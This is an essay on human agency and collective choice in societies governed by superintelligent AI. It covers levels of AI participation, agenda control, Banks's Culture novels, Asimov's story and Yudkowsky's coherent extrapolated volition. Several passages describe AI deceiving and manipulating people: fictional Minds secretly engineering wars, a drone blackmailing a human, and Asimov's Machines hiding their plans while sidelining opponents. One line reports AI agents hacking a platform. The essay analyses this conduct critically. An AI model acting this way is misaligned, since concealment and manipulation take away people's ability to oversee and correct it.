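# Human Agency and Political Choice in Societies Governed by Superintelligent AI

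## What it means for superintelligent AI to govern a society

In a society governed by superintelligent AI, artificial systems far more capable than any person would make, or largely shape, the decisions that governments, firms and voters make today. Philosophers, economists, novelists and AI developers have described versions of this society. In most of them, machines also do nearly all the work, so people live comfortably without jobs. Writers on the subject ask what people would still decide and what they would live for.

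As of late 2026, no society is governed by superintelligent AI, and no known AI system is superintelligent. But AI already does much of the work of building AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, stated in a stock-market filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about how much authority later systems should hold.

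### Basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including planning and persuasion. It would argue a case better than the best barrister and draw up a better city budget than the treasurer, whereas a chess program outperforms people only at chess. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, use the word in roughly this sense. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) defines it more strictly, as intelligence surpassing the sum of human intelligence. Under the first definition, a ministry that pools the work of thousands of specialists might still be able to check a system that outperforms each of them individually, but under the stricter one no human institution could.

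Post-scarcity is a condition in which ordinary goods and services are available to everyone without human labour, though some things remain limited. Tap water in a rich city is a partial example, since people still work to supply it but residents can drink a glass without worrying about the cost. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a whole economy might reach post-scarcity. In their scenario, cheap, generally intelligent machines replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, except where buyers specifically want a human to make something. Growth then speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. Politics would continue, because some things, such as land, would still be limited. A city might get a new hospital for almost no money, but only one building can stand on a given plot, and some residents will live beside the ambulance entrance while others live forty minutes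 away.

Human agency is the ability of people to make choices that affect what happens to them and their society. A bus passenger who can pick her seat but has no say in where the bus goes has a little of it. Many researchers use a less demanding definition, the capacity to act intentionally. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies that definition to both humans and machines. Under it, the passenger is fully an agent because she picks her seat on purpose. The first definition also considers whether her choices change anything that matters to her.

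A collective choice is a decision that a group makes by a shared procedure, as when five friends choose a restaurant by a show of hands. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), this is difficult because people's preferences conflict and something has to combine them into a single decision. The paper argues that this combining usually happens implicitly or not at all when AI systems are built.

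Legitimacy is the right of a ruler or procedure to make binding decisions, as distinct from the power to enforce them. A mugger and a tax inspector can both make someone hand over money, but only the inspector has a right to it. Legitimacy also differs from people's acceptance of a decision, which depends more on whether the procedure seemed fair than on the outcome alone, according to research reviewed in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026). The same paper tested a visualisation that tied a decision to participants' spoken accounts of their own experience, and participants reported more trust and saw the decision as more legitimate. A persuasive AI could presumably produce such feelings whether or not it had any right to rule, so a contented population would not show that its rule was legitimate.

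### Five levels of AI participation

Saying that an AI "governs" can mean very different things. When a city chooses where to build a hospital, for example, an AI could take part in the decision at any of five levels.

| Level | The AI's part in the hospital decision | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advises | Council members list possible sites and ask the AI about travel times, cost and flood risk | Listing the options and choosing among them |
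| 2. Drafts the options | The AI searches the whole city and puts three sites on the ballot | Choosing among the options |
| 3. Carries out a human decision | Residents choose the site; the AI designs, builds and runs the hospital | The choice of site, but few of the details |
| 4. Decides, subject to human reversal | The AI picks the site; the council has ninety days to overturn the choice | The power to take the decision back |
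| 5. Decides finally | The AI picks the site, and no human body can overturn the choice | The freedom to complain |

Engineers have graded machines this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their scale measures how far a user has to be involved in a task, whereas the hospital scale concerns who settles a public question, but one of their arguments applies to both. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very able agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could stay at level 1 indefinitely, and a government could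 put a crude program at level 5.

Most present uses in government lie near the top of the table. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that British officials reviewing the water industry had an AI tool sort more than 50,000 public submissions into themes. The sorting took about two hours, followed by 22 hours of expert checks. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court set an explicit limit on judges' use of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. According to Rost's (2026) summary in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, the court held that the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. Level 3 covers uses such as an AI driving a car. In a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Anthropic's chief executive,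 Dario Amodei, contrasts such uses with AI "running the world."

The best models for level 4 are human institutions. A legislature lets a central bank set interest rates, but it hears the bank's governor testify, checks whether inflation is on target and can replace the leadership. This is revocable delegation, which means handing over a decision while keeping a practical ability to take it back. If half the hospital is standing by the time the council understands why the site was a mistake, the ninety days gave it little practical ability to reverse the decision, and the arrangement has moved towards level 5 even though no one has amended the rules.

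An AI's official title is a poor guide to whether it governs. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual minister for public procurement named Diella. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake, and suggested the programmer. But El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports Rama saying that his government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, whose job was to process data and return quick answers, which by his account makes it an adviser. An undated Albanian government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, describes AI in procurement as an aim for the following autumn.

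### Keeping the vote and losing influence

Human influence does not necessarily shrink steadily from level 1 to level 5. At level 2, residents hold the deciding vote but may still have little influence over the outcome. If the AI shortlists three hospital sites and all three are east of the river, the hospital will be built there however people vote.

Whoever sets the order of votes can sometimes control the result, even when every option stays on the ballot. Suppose a hundred voters in a city are choosing among three hospital sites, Harbour, Station and Hill. Thirty-five rank them Harbour, Station, Hill. Thirty-three rank them Station, Hill, Harbour, and thirty-two rank them Hill, Harbour, Station. Harbour then beats Station by 67 to 33, Station beats Hill by 68 to 32, and Hill beats Harbour by 65 to 35, so each site loses to one of the others. If the city votes on two sites first and then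 puts the winner against the third, and people vote for the site they prefer each time, whoever sets the order decides which site wins. Harbour wins if the first vote is between Station and Hill, Hill wins if it is between Harbour and Station, and Station wins if it is between Hill and Harbour.

Groups with many alternatives usually narrow them first, by committee, by chairman or by common consent, as *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) observes, so opportunities to influence a decision through its agenda are common. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, took up the problem when a flying club had to choose its fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Members disagreed strongly over a few hundred possibilities, and Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, control of the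 agenda alone appears enough to control a group's decision, though they did not know how wide that range was. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) adds that the effect is clear in experiments where committee members could hardly talk to one another. Residents who can argue freely among themselves and demand options left off the agenda are better placed than those committees. It is hard to judge how much better when an AI that sets the agenda understands the voters' preferences more thoroughly than they do and can also out-argue them.

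This can happen even if the AI isn't scheming. Any shortlist of three sites out of forty reflects a view of what makes a site good, and voters who see only the three can't vote on that view. Ji (2026) argues more generally in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a set of options is never neutral, because the system that prepares it has already defined what counts as need, merit or risk.

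Something like level 2 has already reached the US government. According to an adviser cited in Politico's reporting, congressional staff and outside groups draft bills with chatbots, and the House Office of Legislative Counsel lawyers who check them spend longer fixing these drafts than they would writing from scratch (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). The Department of Transportation hopes to have AI do 80 to 90% of the work of writing regulations. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) reports that staff fear they will be left to proofread. The human check survives in the House partly because the drafts are bad. A superintelligence would make few drafting errors, so lawyers would have little to correct and less occasion to ask whether a bill had the right aim.

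### Individual and collective agency

Agency comes in two forms that can vary separately. Individual agency is the ability to run one's own life, such as by choosing where to live, whom to marry and what to study. Collective agency is the ability of people together to set their society's direction. For most of British rule, people in Hong Kong had a good deal of individual agency but little collective agency. They traded, worshipped and moved about with considerable freedom, but London appointed their governor. The early kibbutzim, Israel's communal farms, were closer to the reverse. Members governed the community through a general assembly, but the community decided much that people elsewhere decide for themselves, including what work a member did and where the children slept.

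The same split could appear under AI. A level 5 system, which makes the final decision on every public question, might leave residents free to paint, travel or do nothing. Residents of a city where AI may only advise the council might let a personal assistant plan their careers and friendships.

A society can have collective agency without voting on every minor decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a workable standard, which is that people need a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern what AI does. By this standard, permanently losing the means of revision is alarming, but AI taking over a human task is not alarming in itself. A formal channel for objections may still fall short of the standard. National parliaments in the European Union can force the European Commission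 to review a draft law, but the Commission may then keep it. In 2012, enough parliaments objected to force a review for the first time. There were twelve of them, and the Commission withdrew the draft. Rost notes that the Commission cited a lack of support among member governments and did not accept the parliaments' objection.

Individual agency can also exist in name only. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, in which a person faces a life-changing decision as her own, and drifting, in which she enters a future through inertia or because a procedure carried her there. A person may be happy in a life she drifted into. This is a problem for any defence of AI rule based on people's satisfaction, because a good enough recommender could make people happy while making their decisions for them. Philosophers also worry about domination, which means being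 subject to a power that could interfere arbitrarily, even if it never does.

### The assumption of a well-meaning AI

From here on, we assume that the AI is well-meaning and competent, except where an argument needs the opposite. It wants people's lives to go well, does not deceive them, and is good at achieving its goals. This is not a forecast, since in the summer of 2026 autonomous agents that OpenAI had developed hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

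We suppose that the AI is well-meaning and competent because a hostile or incompetent ruler would make the question too easy. People can object to an AI that lets a city starve without a theory of agency. Rost makes a weaker assumption of the same kind, that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate, because the design of institutions would not matter if it didn't. Even so, he finds serious problems of legitimacy and accountability.

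Good intentions also leave many decisions open. Some residents will want a new hospital built where it would save the most lives, while others will want it in the district that has never had an emergency ward. Both aims are decent, and better traffic data can't determine which should take priority, so a well-meaning AI has to choose one itself or ask the residents.

One of the oldest reasons for holding elections is that voters can dismiss a bad ruler, and assuming that the AI is a good ruler removes that reason. Any remaining case for human decision-making has to rest on the value of deciding for oneself, or on doubt that people could ever confirm that the AI is good.

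### Evidence about a society that does not exist

Fiction can depict a whole society governed by AI, including its schools, quarrels and bored teenagers, as Iain M. Banks does with the Culture, an imaginary civilisation run by benevolent machines. A novel can reveal a drawback that a policy paper leaves out, or show that two attractive features are hard to combine. It cannot show that such a society would last, because the author decides what happens.

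Arguments about this subject reach conditional conclusions. Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence will arrive, without trying to show that it is likely, and work out how policy should shift, whatever weight a reader already gives to values such as economic equality. Such reasoning can prove that a popular inference fails, such as the one from "the AI knows best" to "the AI may rule". But it is only as good as its premises, and premises about minds unlike any yet built are hard to check.

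We can observe real people, including those who don't need to work and those who live under expert bodies they did not elect, but their lives differ greatly from life under a superintelligent AI. People with private incomes still live among others who work for a living. Legislators with a few economists on their staff can tell whether a central bank is missing its inflation target, but Rost doubts that any human institution could judge a superintelligence this way.

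Experiments can isolate a single cause. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that belief in an AI's power to predict people changed how participants reasoned about their own choices, even though the AI had no real predictive ability and no rule or social pressure was involved. In ordinary life these influences are mixed together and would be hard to separate by observation alone. But participants in such experiments face a simple, artificial task and still live in a society run by humans. Surveys reach far more people, but they record what people expect or would accept, which may differ from how they would feel after twenty years of living under AI governance.

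## How decisions are made in Iain M. Banks's fictional Culture

The Culture is a civilisation in a series of science-fiction books by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. About thirty trillion people live in it, spread across the galaxy. They have no money, no laws and no need to work. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the starships and many of the habitats. In his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks explained how this society produces goods, takes votes and deals with murderers, in enough detail that a reader can check for contradictions.

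Most citizens live on Orbitals, artificial rings about ten million kilometres around that can each hold perhaps 50 billion people. A Hub at the centre of each ring houses a controlling AI, often a Mind, which runs the Orbital's transport, factories and communications. Drones, robots about as clever as a human, are citizens too. Banks explained in the interview *In conversation with David Conyers* that he gave them equal rights with humans.

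### An economy without money or jobs

Banks thought a planned economy could be more productive and morally better than a market. He compared the market to evolution, which tries everything and keeps what works, and considered it blind because it could not distinguish unused material from suffering people. He thought planners could look further ahead and aim at agreed goals, but he required the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of the mass of citizens in setting the goals, designing the plans and carrying them out. He believed that real planned economies had always lacked this. Economists have mostly argued instead about whether planners could ever gather enough information.

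The Culture has moved past planning to an economy that Banks considers barely separate from the rest of social life. Machines too simple to be conscious do the manufacturing, so nobody is exploited, and people get what they ask for. Some processes benefit from an intelligent supervisor, and humans or drones may take on the work because they enjoy it. Banks adds that the Culture can adjust the amount of supervision to match how much of it people want to do. A factory could keep a place for a woman who likes looking after it, even if it would run almost as well without her.

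Some things remain scarce in the Culture, such as seats at a live concert. In *Look to Windward* (2000), an Orbital is preparing for the first performance of a famous composer's new work. Any resident could have a perfect simulation of it at home, but more people want to attend in person than the stadium can seat. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (Jacobs, 2009) describes how they start trading for tickets by inviting people they can't stand to dinner, and even agreeing to go camping with them. The Hub's Mind finds it wonderful that they have reinvented money. The Culture can give everyone the food and houses they ask for, but it can't give everyone a seat at the concert, so residents barter for them.

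### Votes, Hubs and rotas

The Culture makes political decisions by referendum. Anyone may propose a ballot on any subject at any time, and each citizen has one vote. When a question concerns only part of a habitat, any human or machine who can reasonably claim to be affected by the result may vote. The Hub or another supervising machine usually carries out the decision and monitors the result. Humans help with the administration mostly by rota, as liaison officers with little decision-making power. Banks connects this with one of the few rules the Culture follows strictly, that the more people want power, the less access to it they should have.

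Suppose some residents of an Orbital want to stop aircraft flying over a lake. They propose a ballot, argue for it on the public information network and win. The Hub reroutes the aircraft, and this month's liaison officer passes on the complaints. On the five-level scale for the hospital decision, this is level 3, in which an AI carries out a human choice. The open agenda is a strength because a Culture citizen who dislikes the options can put another one to the vote, unlike a voter given an AI's shortlist.

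The size of an Orbital makes direct voting harder. If one resident in a million proposed one Orbital-wide ballot a year, a full Orbital of 50 billion people would hold 50,000 votes a year, or about 137 a day. Nobody could follow them all, so residents would probably ask the Hub which ones mattered. Banks writes that individuals have most influence by arguing on the information network, because machines generally carry out the decisions. The Hub might cast only one vote in 50 billion, but it also runs the communications and library that the other voters use to make up their minds. Banks doesn't explain who decides whether a person can "reasonably" claim that a decision affects them, though the Hub would be the obvious one to ask.

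Banks also imagined ways for people to influence their society without voting. Culture citizens can change sex over about a year, simply by wanting to. If one sex had a worse life, people would gradually leave it, and the imbalance would make the unfairness obvious. Similarly, if most people chose to spend their days drugged, it would show that ordinary life needed improving. Such choices are more sincere than survey answers. But they reveal only the dissatisfaction people feel, so someone kept content by a machine would give no sign that anything was wrong.

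### Order without laws

The Culture has no legal code. Banks calls its rules manners, and people enforce them by refusing to speak to offenders, leaving them off party invitations and publishing sarcastic anonymous stories about them. Since goods are plentiful, there is little reason to steal. People who crave power over others mostly play elaborate games. A few acquire ships and leave to try to rule a less advanced planet. Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, is free to follow them and stop them from doing harm.

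A murderer in the Culture gets an offer of treatment and a slap-drone, a machine that follows the killer for life to prevent another murder. Heath points out in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) that such drones remove the need for a criminal justice system, one of the main functions of the state. The punishment is mild compared with life imprisonment. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the hero tells a foreigner that people with slap-drones don't get invited to many parties, which he seems to regard as the worst part of the punishment.

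But Banks describes no trial or appeal. A written law limits the police as well as the suspect, because the suspect can argue that she has not broken it. A citizen who thought her slap-drone unjustified would have no such law to cite, so she would have to persuade her neighbours and the machine that assigned the drone.

### The vote on the Idiran War

The most serious collective choice in the books is the decision to fight the Idirans, a religious empire that was conquering other species. Ships and habitats voted separately on going to war, and most voted in favour. Just before the fighting began, the minority declared itself neutral and split off as the Peace faction. The war caused 851.4 billion casualties and destroyed more than 91 million ships, according to Heath. Many members of the Peace faction never came back, because the Culture would not renounce the future use of force. Those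 who stayed away still have millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals.

When the Culture voted to go to war, the losing side did not have to go along with the decision. A British voter who opposes a war can march against it, but she can't take her town out of it. Banks argued that living in space made this possible for the Culture's dissenters. A state can surround a rebellious town on a planet, but ships and habitats in space have to supply themselves almost entirely, and many can move away. An attacker could destroy one, but would then lose whatever it had hoped to gain by controlling it. Banks described the result as "socialism within, anarchy without", because he expected people who depended on one another for air to cooperate closely inside each habitat, while the habitats dealt with one another as equals.

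However, ships and Orbitals seceded as a whole. A pacifist on an Orbital that chose war had to move or accept the decision, although moving is easy in a society with free transport and spare housing. It is also unclear whether a ship's passengers decided its vote or its Mind decided for them, and what Banks writes about democracy on ships makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

### Who could overrule a Mind?

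Banks writes that a starship and its Mind are so closely united that passengers can hold only certain kinds of vote. Even the most arrogant ships, he says, "at least pretend to listen" when guests suggest adding parkland on board or making a detour to watch a supernova. The ships do not need humans or drones to run them, and he places both "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, quotes an exchange from *The Player of Games* in which a foreigner asks whether a citizen could get hold of a fleet of warships. The hero replies that he could try telling a ship what to do, but wouldn't get very far.

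*Excession* (1996) offers the strongest evidence that the Culture's citizens are not in charge. A mysterious object appears at the edge of Culture space, and a small, informal group of Minds takes over the response. Some of these Minds also want to put an end to the Affront, a neighbouring species that practises systematic cruelty. They manipulate the Affront into stealing a store of old Culture warships, which gives the Culture an excuse to fight. Citizens can't hold a referendum on the scheme because they don't know about it. The main human character enters the story because one ship refuses to help the others unless they deliver him, so that it can try to reconcile him with a former lover. Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, cites the critic David Pattie's remark that the Minds play out the main plot over the humans' heads.

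Minds restrain one another. In a passage that Damnjanović quotes, a ship near the object is firmly advised to leave it alone. The ship could disobey in theory, but in practice it has to defer to those who know better. Minds are bound by manners like everyone else, and one that behaves badly can lose its reputation among its peers. Humans can hardly take part in this, because they can exclude a Mind from social events but would struggle to find out what it had done.

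Secrecy causes similar trouble in *Look to Windward*. Contact finds a species, the Chelgrians, living under a rigid caste system and covertly backs a movement for equality. This leads to a civil war that kills billions, after which the Culture admits what it did. In an interview published by Roberts (2014), Banks defended the method. He argued that no one gets every intervention right and that the Minds would add this failure to their statistics and take fewer risks next time. That answers the charge that Minds don't learn from their mistakes, but the same Minds still decide whether to intervene.

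Individuals can lose control of their own choices too. Special Circumstances, Contact's secret service, wants a champion game-player named Gurgeh to compete in a foreign empire where success at a game determines rank. A discontented drone tempts him into cheating and then blackmails him, and he accepts the mission to escape the threat. The reader learns on the last page that the drone was working for Special Circumstances. Gurgeh believes that he made a hard decision under pressure from one bitter machine, and doesn't know that his own society arranged it.

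The Culture only partly meets the condition that Banks set for a good planned economy. Its citizens can set goals through referendums, at least on the habitats, but they have little part in designing or carrying out the plans, which the Hubs handle. On ships and in secret operations abroad, they may not set the goals either. *Artificial intelligences and political organization* (Rumpala, 2012) describes the Culture as a civilisation founded on anarchist principles in which intelligent machines largely manage the community's affairs. Banks could reply that his condition was meant for poorer societies, where a bad plan leaves people hungry, and that the Culture has outgrown it. That is a fair reply about food and housing, but a weaker one about wars, which are no less important in a society of abundance.

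### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Amputation of Destiny* that the Minds take over the role of main character from humans, an objection that would hold even if the Minds never deceived anyone. He compares the Culture to Narnia, where four children fight the White Witch but the lion Aslan defeats her and could have done so without them. He asks readers whether they would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without the Minds. Anyone who would has accepted that the Minds are, at best, a drawback worth tolerating for those benefits.

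It is a good test of what people value, but it assumes away the reason for having Minds. One reader commented that humans need something like Minds to protect them from other humans who want to seize power. Yudkowsky himself would start with a superintelligence that has no experiences of its own, and let people grow more intelligent at a comfortable pace until they could decide for themselves what kind of galaxy to create. This would spare them from being overshadowed by persons greater than themselves. Whether they would decide more than Culture citizens do depends on what the machine does in the meantime, since even a machine with no inner life could select all the options people choose from.

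Yudkowsky also argues that good works are an unstable justification for life in the Culture. In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks writes that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless", and that its good works abroad were the only justification for its easy life. Yudkowsky responds that if life in the Culture is good, it needs no further justification, and if it isn't, the Culture should change it. He adds that rescuing people can't give life a lasting meaning, because eventually there is nobody left to rescue, and that it can hardly justify the humans' existence, since the Minds could do it better and faster.

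Banks's essay is more moderate than the novel. In the essay, he writes that people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless, and that a life of nothing but enjoyment would be "slightly empty". A person can have a good life and still want to contribute, just as a happily retired doctor may miss her patients. Read this way, Contact satisfies the humans' desire to contribute, but they do not need it to justify their existence. Banks conceded to Roberts that at its worst the Culture resembles a lady of the manor taking baskets of food to the villagers, but he thought even this was better than nothing.

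The point about speed is harder to answer. Banks does give some humans work that a Mind could not easily do. The empire Gurgeh visits would not accept defeat by a machine as it accepts defeat by a man, and *Consider Phlebas* has a handful of humans whose judgement is so reliable that the Minds consult them. But such people are rare in a population of trillions. Contact is a small part of the Culture, and the average citizen seldom meets one of its ships. Banks concedes that Contact's work lets most people feel useful only "vicariously".

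### Heath on a culture with nothing to do

The philosopher Heath begins with how a culture's values have helped societies survive. A society under constant attack admires courage, and an industrial one values punctuality, because people with those habits keep it going. In the Culture, technology solves all the basic problems, so survival no longer depends on anyone's habits or values. He concludes that such a culture spreads by being attractive, like a catchy tune, and that the Culture reproduces through Contact by turning other societies into copies of itself, while its citizens believe they are simply doing the right thing.

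Heath thinks that individuals also lose some of what gives life direction and meaning. People today choose a path in life partly based on things they did not choose, such as their talents, their sex and the country they were born in. Culture citizens can alter their bodies and acquire any skill, so they have fewer fixed traits to guide them. What they do becomes a hobby, as in the utopia of games that Bernard Suits imagined in *The Grasshopper*. Heath thinks hobbies can't give meaning to a life because they are optional, and it would make no difference if someone stopped.

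Banks had already written something close to a reply to Heath in *Use of Weapons* (1990), in a conversation that Damnjanović quotes. A man who usually studies alien religions also spends time cleaning tables. His research is never finished, because new examples and arguments keep arriving, but "when you clean a table you clean a table". He could stop whenever he liked and a machine could take over, but he still feels that he has achieved something by cleaning the table. Heath could fairly answer that this is not much to base a four-century life on.

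Banks and Heath flatly disagree about Contact. Banks writes in his essay that the Culture avoids encouraging immigration, which it regards as too much like colonialism, and tries to help other civilisations develop their own potential without turning them into small copies of itself. Yet a character in *Use of Weapons* suspects that the Culture wants others to resemble it, even in having machines in charge. The Chelgrian case supports this suspicion. One reader of Heath's essay argued that every society tries to pass on its values, so the accusation is not specific to the Culture. The Peace faction is also a problem for Heath's argument, since it gave up spreading the Culture's values by force and survived.

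### The Culture as a managed population

A darker reading is that the citizens are content because the Minds have made them so. Jacobs notes that the Minds invented the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think. When Gurgeh spends months speaking a foreign language, a drone notices his personality changing. Citizens can release mood-altering drugs from glands in their own brains, and the machines provide endless entertainment. Jacobs infers that the Minds are good at predicting people who speak their language and use their drugs, and much worse at predicting everyone else, which would explain the disaster with the Chelgrians. If he is right, the referendums are weak evidence that citizens hold power, because a government that had shaped the voters could safely let them vote on anything.

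Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, argue that the novels make it seem normal to readers for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf, and so risk bypassing democratic choice. They list Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the admirers of the series, which he has called the best picture of a future after human-level AI. They read the books as ironic rather than as a simple endorsement of what Banks described, and believe that technology executives miss the irony.

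The text offers some defence of the Culture. Citizens can tell the Minds to stop monitoring them, and as far as Jacobs can tell, the Minds comply, at least for a while. Banks writes that nothing in the Culture is compulsory. People may live forever, have themselves stored and woken later, or leave for another civilisation, although those who leave lose access to the Culture's technology. Many outsiders in the books also argue that the Culture is hollow, and several are intelligent and sympathetic. But these freedoms last only as long as the Minds choose to respect them, and philosophers who write about domination object to this kind of dependence.

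Banks was open about the Culture having altered its people. Almost all of them carry engineered genes, and he told Roberts that humans as they are now are probably incapable of building such a society because they are too prone to violence and to hating strangers. His openness weakens the accusation of a secret plot. But because the population has been altered, its peaceful politics are little evidence of how unaltered people would behave under the same institutions.

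### Asimov's hidden planners

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines mean well, like the Culture's Minds, but do not tell people what they are doing. Four computers, called the Machines, plan the world's economy. Stephen Byerley, the leading politician, notices small failures, such as a surplus of steel and delays to a canal, and suspects that members of an anti-machine movement have been ignoring the Machines' instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines expected this disobedience and allowed for it. They have been using small losses to move their opponents out of positions of influence, and they keep this secret because the truth would hurt people's pride.

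People still hold all the offices in Asimov's world, but they have lost control of the economy without noticing. Culture citizens at least know that Minds run their habitats, and they can ask a Hub what it is doing and call a referendum on it. That right is of little use to people who don't know there is anything to vote on. Banks's Minds conceal things mainly in their dealings with foreigners, where they also make their worst decisions.

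As a political design, the Culture is more coherent on its habitats than on its ships or in its dealings abroad. Its citizens' freedom seems to depend less on voting than on being able to leave. An outvoted habitat can go its own way and live as well as before, because energy and raw materials are available almost everywhere. If one machine ran a city's only water supply, the same referendums would leave the losing side with nowhere to go. Readers can work this out from the books, but not whether a real superintelligence would let the Peace faction leave, because Banks chose to write Minds that did.

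## Proposals from philosophers and AI developers for who would decide

Banks could write fictional Minds that let dissenters leave, but anyone who proposes a real system has to explain where its goals would come from and what would happen to people who disagreed with those goals. One proposal would have the AI work out what humanity as a whole wants. Others would split the world into communities that people could leave. The heads of the largest AI companies say people should stay in charge, but in November 2026 they argued publicly about what that means.

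### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. He began by distinguishing a person's decision from their volition. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision, but Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is to have box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

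The AI counts the wishes of everyone alive when it starts, which in 2004 meant about six billion people, and gives the programmers' wishes no extra weight. The programmers don't have to decide in advance whether chimpanzees should count too, because the people already included could settle that through the same process.

The AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed to predict what they would wish for if they changed in four ways. They would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They would think faster and better, and so notice a simple plan where they now favour a clumsy one. They would also be more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the AI would leave the killing out of his volition. Finally, they would have "grown up farther together",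 so the AI would try to predict how years of contact and argument would change people's minds, and not just what each person would conclude alone.

Each change takes the forecast further from the person as she is now. Yudkowsky calls a volition short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, and long-distance if she would find it incomprehensible. For many smokers, the wish to quit is very short-distance. A wish that only a much more intelligent version of the smoker could understand might be so long-distance that she wouldn't recognise it as hers.

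### When wishes conflict

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. He also made it easier to stop something than to start it. Suppose the AI predicts that people's distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today can understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

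Where the AI could not predict what people would come to want, it would leave the options open and wait for them to decide. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would have to stop safely and visibly rather than guess.

Yudkowsky weakened these protections within two days of drafting the paper. He added that a strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the whole process, including the rules about conflict, because a rule that demands compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it takes a compromise. He also left out a bill of rights. He accepted that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even on reflection, they might vote to take away the other 20%'s say. But he thought that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them would amount to taking over the world.

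His main safeguard was a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person whom the programmers could appoint to look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off, but they could not steer it towards an outcome they preferred. He allowed them about three attempts before they should consider themselves incompetent. He was unsure whether even a judge should see the outcome, because a judge might veto real moral progress. An American from 1800 who saw the America of 2000, for example, might have approved of the end of slavery but recoiled from interracial marriage.

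He imagined that after launch the AI might set a few background rules, simple enough for anyone to learn, and otherwise leave people's lives alone. His example of a present-day background rule is that people grow old and die. The AI would give civilisation "emergency first aid" without doing humanity's work for it. As people grew wiser and their votes came to match their volitions, the system would turn into direct voting.

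So people would get the vote once they were likely to use it as they would if they were better informed. If a resident thought she was ready now, her only recourse would be the AI's forecast of what she would think later. The AI would give her present opinion some weight in that forecast, but the forecast could still override it.

### A predicted choice and a choice made

The central objection to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is that predicting what people would choose, however accurately, is not the same as getting their authorisation. Suppose a town is about to vote on a new bridge, and a forecaster who is never wrong announces that 58% will vote in favour. If the council cancelled the vote to save money and built the bridge, the residents would get the same bridge, but they would not have authorised it. Similarly, a surgeon who correctly predicts that her patient will agree to an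 operation still has to ask him.

Some choices also create the preference that the AI is supposed to discover. A student who would be equally happy as a nurse or a carpenter becomes attached to nursing by taking it up, and until then there may be no hidden wish to find. Yudkowsky can accept this case because his AI is meant to leave such questions open, but he can't give the same reply about the patient, whose answer is perfectly predictable.

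Yudkowsky himself comes close to the objection when discussing how people should treat one another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he writes, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's real wishes over Fred's protests. His reasons are that humans predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's good. A well-meaning superintelligence would have neither fault, so he thinks different precautions apply to it. But Fred might want the last word because it is his life, whether or not his friends have these faults.

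Samantha Atkins, a reader whose question appears in the paper, complained that the AI would be an "alien 'gift'" and asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead. Yudkowsky replied that CEV would give people a breathing space in which to grow up. It was a starting point, meant to find out what system people wanted, which might be a constitution, a legislature, a different AI or none. He also denied in a mailing-list post that humanity's collective volition would be something external for the AI to serve. He argued that if the design worked, starting the AI would itself be an act of humanity's extrapolated will.

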